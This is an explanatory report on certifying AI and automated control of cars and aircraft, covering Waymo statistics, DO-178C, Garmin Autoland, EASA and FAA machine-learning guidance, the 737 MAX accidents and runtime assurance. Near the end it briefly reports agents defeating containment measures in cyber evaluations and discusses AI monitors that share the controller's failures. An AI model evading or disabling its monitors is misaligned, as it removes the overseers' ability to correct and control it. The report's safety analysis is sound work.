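Human drivers crash often enough to make a useful benchmark. Waymo would have needed about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars had fewer such crashes than average drivers. It could show an advantage on minor injuries sooner, and then on rarer and worse outcomes as the miles added up.

Aviation has no such easy first step. Waymo's record is probably the largest body of evidence on unsupervised AI control of a vehicle. At an average of 20 miles per hour, its cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours. Even if they had never had a serious crash, that would show only that the rate of serious crashes is below about one in 4.5 million hours, which is more than 200 times the FAA's limit.

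Early failures were also easier to accept in cars than in airliners. A car can usually stop, and most car crashes injure few people or nobody. Developers could start with a safety driver in a small area and learn from minor crashes before they expanded. If developers took the same approach with an airliner, its first serious failure might kill hundreds of people.

Even for cars, the operating record came after the decision to remove the driver. Waymo uses a safety case to decide in advance whether a release is safe enough. It states that its crash comparisons do not establish this, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the decision was sound.

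### What resets when the software changes

The failure-free bound applies to one fixed system, but Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software and several generations of vehicles. The company defends pooling them because recent versions account for most of the miles and splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but the pooled data are weaker evidence about the next software version.

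How much of the record applies to an updated system depends on what changed. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to one part does not affect the others. Retraining a neural network changes weights throughout it, so an update that improves its driving near school buses could also change how it drives elsewhere. Tests on old scenarios can catch some of these side effects, but only in the situations those scenarios cover.

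Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month. A new version would have to drive for most of a month without a serious crash to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. To pass Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths, it would have to stay unchanged for about 16 months. Operators of general-purpose AI agents would find it hard to wait that long, because at the current rate of progress, an agent left unchanged for 16 months would have a time horizon about one-twentieth that of the newest models.

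## Aircraft: how automatic flight is approved, and what EASA proposes for machine learning

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and testing alone can't show this. The manufacturer therefore also argues from the design and from how its engineers developed it. Regulators have approved a good deal of automatic flight on this basis, including a system that can land a small aircraft when its pilot can't. But the argument requires engineers to explain what each part of the software is for, which they generally can't do for a neural network.

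### From severity to a design

Rule 25.1309 is the central requirement for airliner systems, and the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both publish it under that number. In August 2024 the FAA standardised the safety assessment criteria across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines (FAA, *N 8110.120*).

Engineers begin by listing each function of the aircraft and the ways it can fail. A blank airspeed display and a display with a plausible but wrong speed are separate entries, because pilots notice a blank screen at once but may trust a wrong number. Each entry, called a failure condition, goes into one of the five severity classes, and the class limits how often it may occur. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure condition, once in 10 million for a hazardous one and once in a billion for a catastrophic one.

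The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Serious accidents with operational or airframe causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours. This equal division would be harder to defend if one AI agent handled navigation, engines and radio, since a single error could trigger several of the 100 conditions.

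Engineers then divide each limit among the parts of the design. Suppose two independent computers can each provide a function whose loss would be catastrophic. If each computer fails once in 32,000 hours and both are working at the start of every hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Neither computer has to be nearly as dependable as the function. But this calculation covers only hardware. If both computers run the same program, a fault in it can stop both.

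### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Manufacturers deal with software faults mainly by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Each piece of software has a level, from A to E, based on the worst failure it could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

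| Worst failure | Level | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | No coverage requirement |

Suppose an autopilot should disconnect if the pilot presses a button or pushes hard on the controls. At level B, the tests must include one case where it disconnects and one where it doesn't. At level A, they must also show that the button and the push each work alone, which takes three tests: neither, only the button and only the push. Developers must also trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is a warning sign, because nobody has decided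 what it should do.

Under DO-178C, a software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not derive one from it for their probability calculations. Level A therefore does not mean that anyone has shown a program to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot show this, and software faults are systematic rather than random. Confidence that rigour makes such faults rare rests on engineering judgement and decades of experience with software developed this way. Nobody has measured how much each objective lowers the failure rate.

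The method also does little to check whether the requirements are right. The Boeing 737 MAX's software met its specification, but the specification was wrong.

The required level can also depend on redundancy. If a catastrophe could happen only when two independent parts both went wrong, ARP4754A, the guideline for whole systems, lets a manufacturer develop both to level B instead of one to level A. The manufacturer has to justify the independence, and Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why separate programming teams alone are not enough.

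A benchmark score has no obvious place in this scheme, because the regulator wants to know why each part behaves as it does and the score only measures how often the finished system succeeded.

### Garmin Autoland

The avionics company Garmin introduced its emergency Autoland system in 2019. The FAA first certified it in 2020, for the Piper M600, a small turboprop. Once activated, the system controls the rest of the flight. It selects an airport based on distance, weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, flies there, and sends air traffic control synthetic voice messages about what it is doing. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

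Autoland may act in only two situations. It can engage automatically when it determines that the pilot is unable to fly, or a passenger can press a button (NewsNation, *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*). The FAA certified the system for the Epic E1000 AX in September 2026, and passengers in that aircraft can activate it from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). A pilot who is fit to fly can switch it off.

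The software is conventional. Engineers wrote the rules it uses to pick a runway, so ordinary development assurance methods apply. The FAA certifies the installation for each aircraft model, and its guidance is less strict for small aircraft than for airliners. For the simplest piston aircraft, the limit for catastrophic failures is about one per million flight hours.

Autoland is unusually easy to justify because, without it, the passengers will almost certainly die if the only pilot collapses. Even a system that failed one landing in ten would save nine of every ten such flights. Routine use would require far greater reliability, since airlines make roughly 100,000 landings a day and even a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean a crash about every ten days. The bigger worry with an emergency system is that it might take over from a healthy pilot, so the pilot's ability to disengage it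 is very important.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

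Both pilots were conscious, although early reports described the event as the rescue of an incapacitated crew because the system had announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically and that the pilots, facing complex flying conditions, chose to monitor it rather than disengage it. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they called that decision a "conservative judgment". The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation when AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* appeared.

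The landing was therefore a success for supervised automation, but it was a single trial. One success in one attempt supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that a system fails less than 95% of the time. The evidence that Autoland works comes from its development and testing. The mistaken announcement did no harm, but it shows that a system can take appropriate action even when it has wrongly assessed the condition of the people on board.

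Automation is also spreading to routine phases of flight. In October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions, which are extra requirements for a novel design, for an automatic takeoff system on Embraer's E195-E2. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that the company bills it as the first for commercial passenger jets. The proposal covers how variation in the speed at which the aircraft lifts its nose affects the runway length it needs. Regulators typically approve automation this way, by defining one function narrowly and examining what its errors could do.

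### What a learned component breaks

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, concludes that the agency's existing regulations should be adequate for AI that stops learning before it enters service. Those regulations require a system to perform its intended function and any failures to have acceptable effects, whatever the technology. The gap is in the methods manufacturers use to show that a system meets these requirements.

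The first difficulty is that an engineer can write a requirement such as "detect the runway", but cannot break it down into requirements for individual weights in a neural network, because training sets the weights from examples. This also prevents traceability, since nobody can tell which requirement a given weight serves.

Coverage is also not a meaningful measure for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that nearly every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Testers therefore can't use gaps in coverage to decide what to test next, as they do with unexecuted lines in ordinary code. They also can't test every input, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

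The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which undermines the standard analysis of how each part can fail and what effect that would have. It suggests extensive stress testing as a partial remedy. Such testing helps to find faults but provides only limited evidence that a system will almost never fail.

One project shows that the FAA can approve a learned component, though in a role where a wrong answer does little harm. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used a small neural network to recommend fuel-saving cruise altitudes, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence it would need, including a description of the operating domain, the training data and the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the project as a deliberate low-risk trial. The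 software was level D, and the pilot decided whether to follow the advice.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the latest version, which includes a level 0 for background analysis with no link to a decision.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
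| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach a goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | None |

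Level 1 is advice and level 2 is supervised automation. Level 3B is unsupervised control. Level 3A is also unsupervised control for any error the system fails to detect, because the remote person relies on the system's alerts.

For machine learning, EASA proposes to supplement development assurance with what it calls learning assurance. Since nobody can trace the behaviour of a trained model to written requirements, the developer has to justify the data and the training process instead. In outline, the developer:

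1. defines the conditions in which the model must work;
2. shows that the data cover those conditions and have correct labels;
3. trains the model and tests it on separate data;
4. estimates how much worse it could do on new inputs, and checks its response to noise and unusual cases;
5. shows that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one that passed the tests.

The fourth step requires a numerical bound on how far performance in service could fall short of performance in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that about 1.5/ε² independent test cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than ε above the measured one. A margin of one percentage point therefore takes 15,000 cases, and a margin of one in 100,000 takes 15 billion. If the test produces no errors, far fewer cases are enough, about 3/ε, but both figures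 hold only if the inputs in service resemble those in the test. Learning assurance requires the developer to defend that resemblance in detail, which is a real improvement on a test score alone but does not guarantee that the inputs will be similar.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially exclude machine-learning parts at levels A and B, and accept only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known correct answers.

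The formal rules are at an even earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications responding to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers only levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to aircrew.

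### Level 3: oversight without a person

EASA first set out guidance for level 3 in June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation", and also covers reinforcement learning. EASA took comments on the document until 12 August. The document shows how EASA is thinking about unsupervised control, but it does not authorise any because it is not binding.

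According to the blog summary, the paper proposes two replacements for the person in the cockpit. Under remote oversight, someone intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a human.

Delegated oversight depends on which of the controller's errors the overseer can detect and whether the two fail independently. If both are neural networks trained on similar data, the overseer may approve serious errors because it makes the same ones. A simpler overseer with written rules would be easier to trust. It could check that the aircraft is not too slow, too low or heading for a mountain, but not whether the controller was right to continue to an airport where the weather is getting worse.

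The FAA raises a related question in its roadmap: if a backup system can guarantee safe performance, why not use it all the time? One answer is that a backup doesn't have to get the aircraft to its destination. If an AI controller failed, something like Autoland could take over and land at the nearest suitable airport, which is acceptable in an emergency but impractical for routine airline flights. It would still need working sensors, controls and engines, a runway within reach, and a reliable signal of when to take over.

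EASA's paper also introduces a net safety benefit, under which the developer of an AI system that clearly makes flying safer overall could receive a one-level reduction in the assurance required. This would correct a bias in the current approach, which accounts for the harm a new system might cause but not the accidents it might prevent. According to the blog summary, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would be unlikely to help an agent in sole control of an airliner. The scope is also limited to AI for specific jobs. This includes large language models but excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA believes no one can certify at present.

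In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised regulators to ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Weitering (2024) reports in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA's earlier roadmap put fully autonomous airliners at around 2050, while the FAA gave no date.

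### A standard that stops at level C

For conventional software, manufacturers can use DO-178C in both the United States and Europe. Its planned counterpart for machine learning is a joint document that the standards body SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, and nothing above level C.

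A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Even if the standard is published on schedule, it would therefore not cover an AI agent in unsupervised control of an airliner, for two reasons. The agent's worst failure would be catastrophic, which calls for level A, two levels above the standard's limit. Companies also train today's agents partly through reinforcement learning, which the first edition excludes.

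Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties such as the expected error, the level of confidence and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. These figures would be closer to a test score than anything in DO-178C, but they would apply only to one function in a defined operating domain.

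In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned to draft policies on AI in aircraft certification by the end of that year and papers on specific uses by early 2026. It thought shared methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject. Individual projects can continue without a general policy because the roadmap takes a case-by-case approach. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on research that ended in 2024, concludes that assurance methods and certification still need significant advances.

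### Proving properties of a neural network

For some small networks, mathematical proof can replace testing. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together these take up only a few megabytes.

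In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues tried to prove that these networks obey certain rules. One rule was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed to which the rule applies, while a test can check only particular combinations.

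The method uses the networks' simple structure, in which each of a network's 300 units passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a given pattern of units that are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can check whether any solution breaks the rule. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups. Katz and colleagues proved the rule about approaching aircraft for 42 networks. For another rule, the solver found an input for which a network gave forbidden advice, which is also useful because random testing could easily have missed it.

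Proofs of this kind would be strong evidence at any assurance level, because they don't depend on how often an input occurs. However, they require an exact definition of the inputs they cover. ACAS Xu takes in a few physical quantities, so an engineer can define "straight ahead", but nobody can write a comparable definition of every camera image that contains a runway. The proof also assumes that the sensors are right, and it covers only one piece of advice at a time, though avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. The aircraft's computer can round numbers differently from the arithmetic in the proof.

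Size is the other obstacle to proof. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Qwen3-8B, the small language model in Zhao's experiments, has about 600,000 times as many, and leading agents are probably much larger. Proof is therefore more promising for a small monitor or a single function than for an agent that runs the whole flight.

### Could an AI agent earn a pilot's licence?

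Human pilots also qualify without anyone tracing their neurons to requirements. A US airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of experience and must pass a written exam, a flight test and then regular checks. It seems fair to ask why an AI agent that passes the same exams, and many more, shouldn't qualify in the same way.

The proposal has strengths. Examiners see a human candidate handle perhaps a few dozen emergencies, but they could give an agent a million, repeat any that looked doubtful, and apply the result to every identical copy. Suppose an agent handled a million different simulated emergencies without a failure, and real emergencies arise once in 1,000 flight hours. The failure-free bound would then support a claim that the rate of fatal mishandling is below about three per billion flight hours, which is close to the FAA's limit for a single failure condition.

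That result depends on the simulator containing every kind of emergency in realistic proportions. If one real emergency in 1,000 is of a kind the simulator omits, and the agent always mishandles that kind, it mishandles one emergency per million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the limit. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no fatal mistakes in routine flight.

The same gap exists in licensing human pilots. By the same bound, 1,500 hours without an accident show only that a pilot's accident rate is below one per 500 hours. Examiners accept so little evidence because they know a great deal about people. Someone who calmly handles an engine failure over one airport will very probably cope over another, and will still recognise a runway when a controller phrases an instruction oddly. Decades of accident records confirm that pilots who pass these tests usually fly safely.

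That presumption is not yet justified for AI agents. They still occasionally fail trivial tasks, and rewording a request or lengthening the instructions can change their results. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would handle untested situations than of how a person would. Wrongly passing an agent would also matter more, because the same model could be flying thousands of aircraft.

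The FAA rejects the analogy on other grounds. It writes in its roadmap that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. The designer remains responsible for the AI. Treating software as a crew member could blur that responsibility and lead pilots to expect it to make the mistakes a human would. This is a good reason not to give an agent legal responsibility, but it doesn't rule out using exam results as evidence in the designer's case for approval.

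Some in the industry want regulators to judge a function by how it behaves, whatever technology it uses. One of them argues in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network, only that it works and alerts them if it fails. This view still relies on a pilot to receive the alert. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that without a pilot, regulators also have to decide what authority a machine has to change a flight's plans.

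A licence doesn't entitle a human to fly an airliner alone, either. Airlines use two pilots, who check each other's work and can take over from each other. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the findings in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, extended minimum-crew operations could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

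The study identified problems including fatigue, the grogginess of a pilot woken to help in an emergency, incapacitation, toilet breaks, heavier workload and the loss of cross-checking. An AI agent doesn't sleep or need the toilet, so the study is not direct evidence against one. But an agent alone in the cockpit would also lose cross-checking, which catches errors that the person flying has not noticed. A second copy of the same model would restore much less of that protection than a second human does.

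## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about recovery that failed

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that the two pilots would recognise a failure and correct it in time. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, software responded by pushing the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

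The accidents are evidence about safety arguments that tolerate a failure because someone is expected to catch it. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional and used no machine learning, so the accidents are not evidence about neural networks.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

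The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, explains that MCAS ran in one of two flight control computers. The computers alternated between flights, and each read the sensor on its own side.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the angle of attack still appeared high. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* traces this repetition to a single mistake: MCAS reset itself whenever the pilots adjusted the stabiliser, when it should have waited for the angle to fall below the threshold. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

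### How a fatal failure was classed as "major"

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the middle of five severity classes. That class allows one failure in 100,000 flight hours. It also did not require Boeing to do two detailed analyses. The first works out what the failure of each part would lead to, and the second works out which combinations of failures could cause a given outcome. KNKT concluded that the first analysis could have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

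The sensors themselves easily met the limit. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one every 10 million hours.

Outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, Boeing classed the same failure as hazardous, which means it may occur at most once in 10 million hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in that outer range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, notes that this is not a standard way to show compliance. With that factor, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes they are independent,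 which is hard to defend because a system that wrongly pushes the nose down can itself carry the aircraft out of its normal range.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by 0.6° at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5° at low speeds, out of a total nose-down range of 4.2°. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued in September 2019, reports that pilots reassessed the danger in a simulator after the change and left its hazard classification unchanged. According to KNKT, however, no simulator test of an MCAS failure let the stabiliser move the full 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would correct each in turn.

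The approval process made the weakness harder to see. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, regulators concentrate on what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, but connecting them to a new function created the danger. A company that fitted an AI controller to an existing aircraft could easily miss the same kind of interaction.

### Four seconds to respond

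FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a simulated malfunction, usually one second for recognition and three for reaction. The wait makes the test harder, since the aircraft has to remain controllable even if the pilot is a little slow. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat the same four seconds as the time within which an ordinary pilot would respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1°, which should have been easy to overcome.

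The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. Three of those seconds date back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In several FAA studies, non-airline pilots, including private pilots, took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that airline pilots were also much slower than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

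The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he did not use the switches that move the stabiliser until MCAS had been moving it for ten seconds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would promptly use those switches to remove the force they felt on the column. Neither Lion Air crew did so consistently. A safeguard can respond in time and still fail to finish the correction, so its reaction time is a poor substitute for its measured coverage.

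### What the crews faced

Besides activating MCAS, the false reading triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but none of these warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots.

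A broken sensor both created the emergency and made the pilots less able to deal with it. Tests of pilots' response to MCAS alone could not measure how well they would respond to a broken sensor.

The Lion Air pilots also lacked information. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on aircraft without an optional display.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Maintenance staff had just installed a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. After 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, the crew solved the problem with a pair of cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They moved the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before departure, which KNKT believes helped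 him identify the problem.

On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little. By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, well over the 75-pound limit in the regulations, and the aircraft was still descending.

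The Ethiopian crew had a better chance of understanding the problem, because Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months earlier, as the NTSB later pointed out. They used the cut-out switches, but by then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again.

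Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions mattered. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a single probable cause, MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* recounts that the NTSB wanted the report to include the crew's handling of the emergency as well. The disagreement matters for assigning blame but matters little for a safety case, because if ordinary, qualified pilots often respond wrongly to a failure, coverage is low even if better pilots would have coped.

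### What changed in the aircraft and the rules

The FAA (2020) set out the redesign in November 2020, when it allowed the MAX to fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also requires simulator training on MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

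Most of these changes make the aircraft less dependent on a quick and correct response from the pilots. They were possible because a 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, so having it off is a safe state. Two sensors are enough for a function that may stop whenever they disagree, but a controller that has to keep flying the aircraft needs a third sensor or some other source of information to determine which one is right.

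The rules changed more slowly. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directs the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had also urged the FAA to speed up a revision of rule 25.1309 that an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The FAA completed that revision in August 2024.

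The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond if it can justify that expectation. The guidance requires better evidence than before, but it still treats the pilots' response as something that either will or won't happen.

### How much a safeguard has to catch

The reasoning behind any such argument fits in one line:

rate of harm = failure rate × (1 − coverage)

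KNKT found that Boeing's assessment treated crews as completely reliable, which in effect set coverage at 100%. The predicted rate of harm is then zero, however often the sensor fails. If the sensor gave a false reading once in 10 million hours, meeting the FAA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours would have required 99% coverage, which is HSE's figure for plant operators with exceptionally good alarms and training. Of the three crews known to have faced this failure, one recovered. If coverage had been 99%, the chance of losing at least two of the three aircraft would have been about one in 3,400.

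An AI controller would probably fail much more often than a sensor. Suppose it makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. To limit catastrophes to one in a billion hours, its safeguard can miss no more than one error in a million, so coverage must be at least 99.9999%.

Even a rare common cause makes that impossible. Let m be the chance that the safeguard misses an ordinary error, and β the share of the controller's errors whose cause also defeats the safeguard. Then

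1 − coverage = β + (1 − β) × m

With m at one in a million, the results are:

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Rate of harm | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion hours | 1 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 91 million hours | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million hours | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 hours | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 hours | 100,000 |

The last row uses the share that The 61508 Association assumed for three pressure sensors. In every row but the first, common causes account for nearly all the harm, so improving the safeguard's performance on ordinary errors would barely reduce it. In experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their individual reliabilities gave an invalid result.

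Adding a safeguard does not avoid the problem of testing either. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one error in a million, engineers would need to see it catch about three million in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take about three billion hours of operation, as long as testing the whole system directly. They could save time by injecting errors in a simulator, as Boeing did with the stabiliser, but the result would then depend on whether the injected errors resembled real ones, including everything else that goes wrong at the same time.

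These requirements would be looser if the controller were more dependable. If it made a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours, the safeguard could miss one in 10,000 of those errors. But the missed errors would have to include any due to the common causes, which could therefore account for at most 0.01% of errors.

### What recovery requires

A safeguard catches a failure only if all of these conditions hold:

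- **Detection.** Something has to notice the failure, including when the controller believes that all is well. On flight 610 the two sensors differed by 21° from the take-off roll onwards, but MCAS never compared them.
- **Enough time.** Detection, decision and correction must all fit into the time before harm becomes unavoidable. Two full MCAS activations without correction were enough to take the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.
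- **A safe state.** One has to exist, and the system has to reach it early enough. Disconnecting the stabiliser's motor was safe if the stabiliser was near its normal position, but much less so once it was far out of place.
- **A fallback that does not share the fault.** The hand-operated wheel needed no sensor or motor. But the force needed to turn it grows with speed and with the distance the stabiliser has moved, so the emergency itself could make the fallback harder to use.
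- **Authority to switch.** The safeguard must be able to take control, and the failed part must be unable to prevent it. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was operating.

The last condition needs particular care with AI agents because they can act on the software around them. Pan and colleagues describe cyber evaluations in which agents defeated the measures meant to contain them, and recommend independent gates that an agent cannot waive. For an aircraft, this would mean that the controller could not change or switch off its monitor.

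### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an attempt to build these conditions into the design. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. If a simple monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave set limits, a switch hands control to a simple backup, such as one that levels the wings and climbs. Engineers verify the monitor, switch and backup to a high assurance level so that they don't have to verify the complex controller to that level.

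ASTM International describes this arrangement in its standard F3269, which it first published in 2017 for drones and extended to aircraft in general in 2021. F-16 fighters carry a similar system, except that it overrides a human pilot. It compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If an aircraft is descending at 25 feet per second and switching to the backup takes two seconds, the aircraft loses 50 feet before the backup does anything. If the backup then slows the descent at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft loses almost another 50 feet before it stops descending. The monitor must step in about 100 feet above the lowest safe height, and earlier still if the descent is faster or the aircraft responds slowly.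 Calculating such margins for every combination of speed, weight, weather and damage is much harder.

A monitor, like the rule-based overseer for EASA's level 3, can enforce only limits that somebody has written down. A poor decision, such as continuing towards worsening weather, may not break any of these limits until the aircraft has too little fuel for an alternative.

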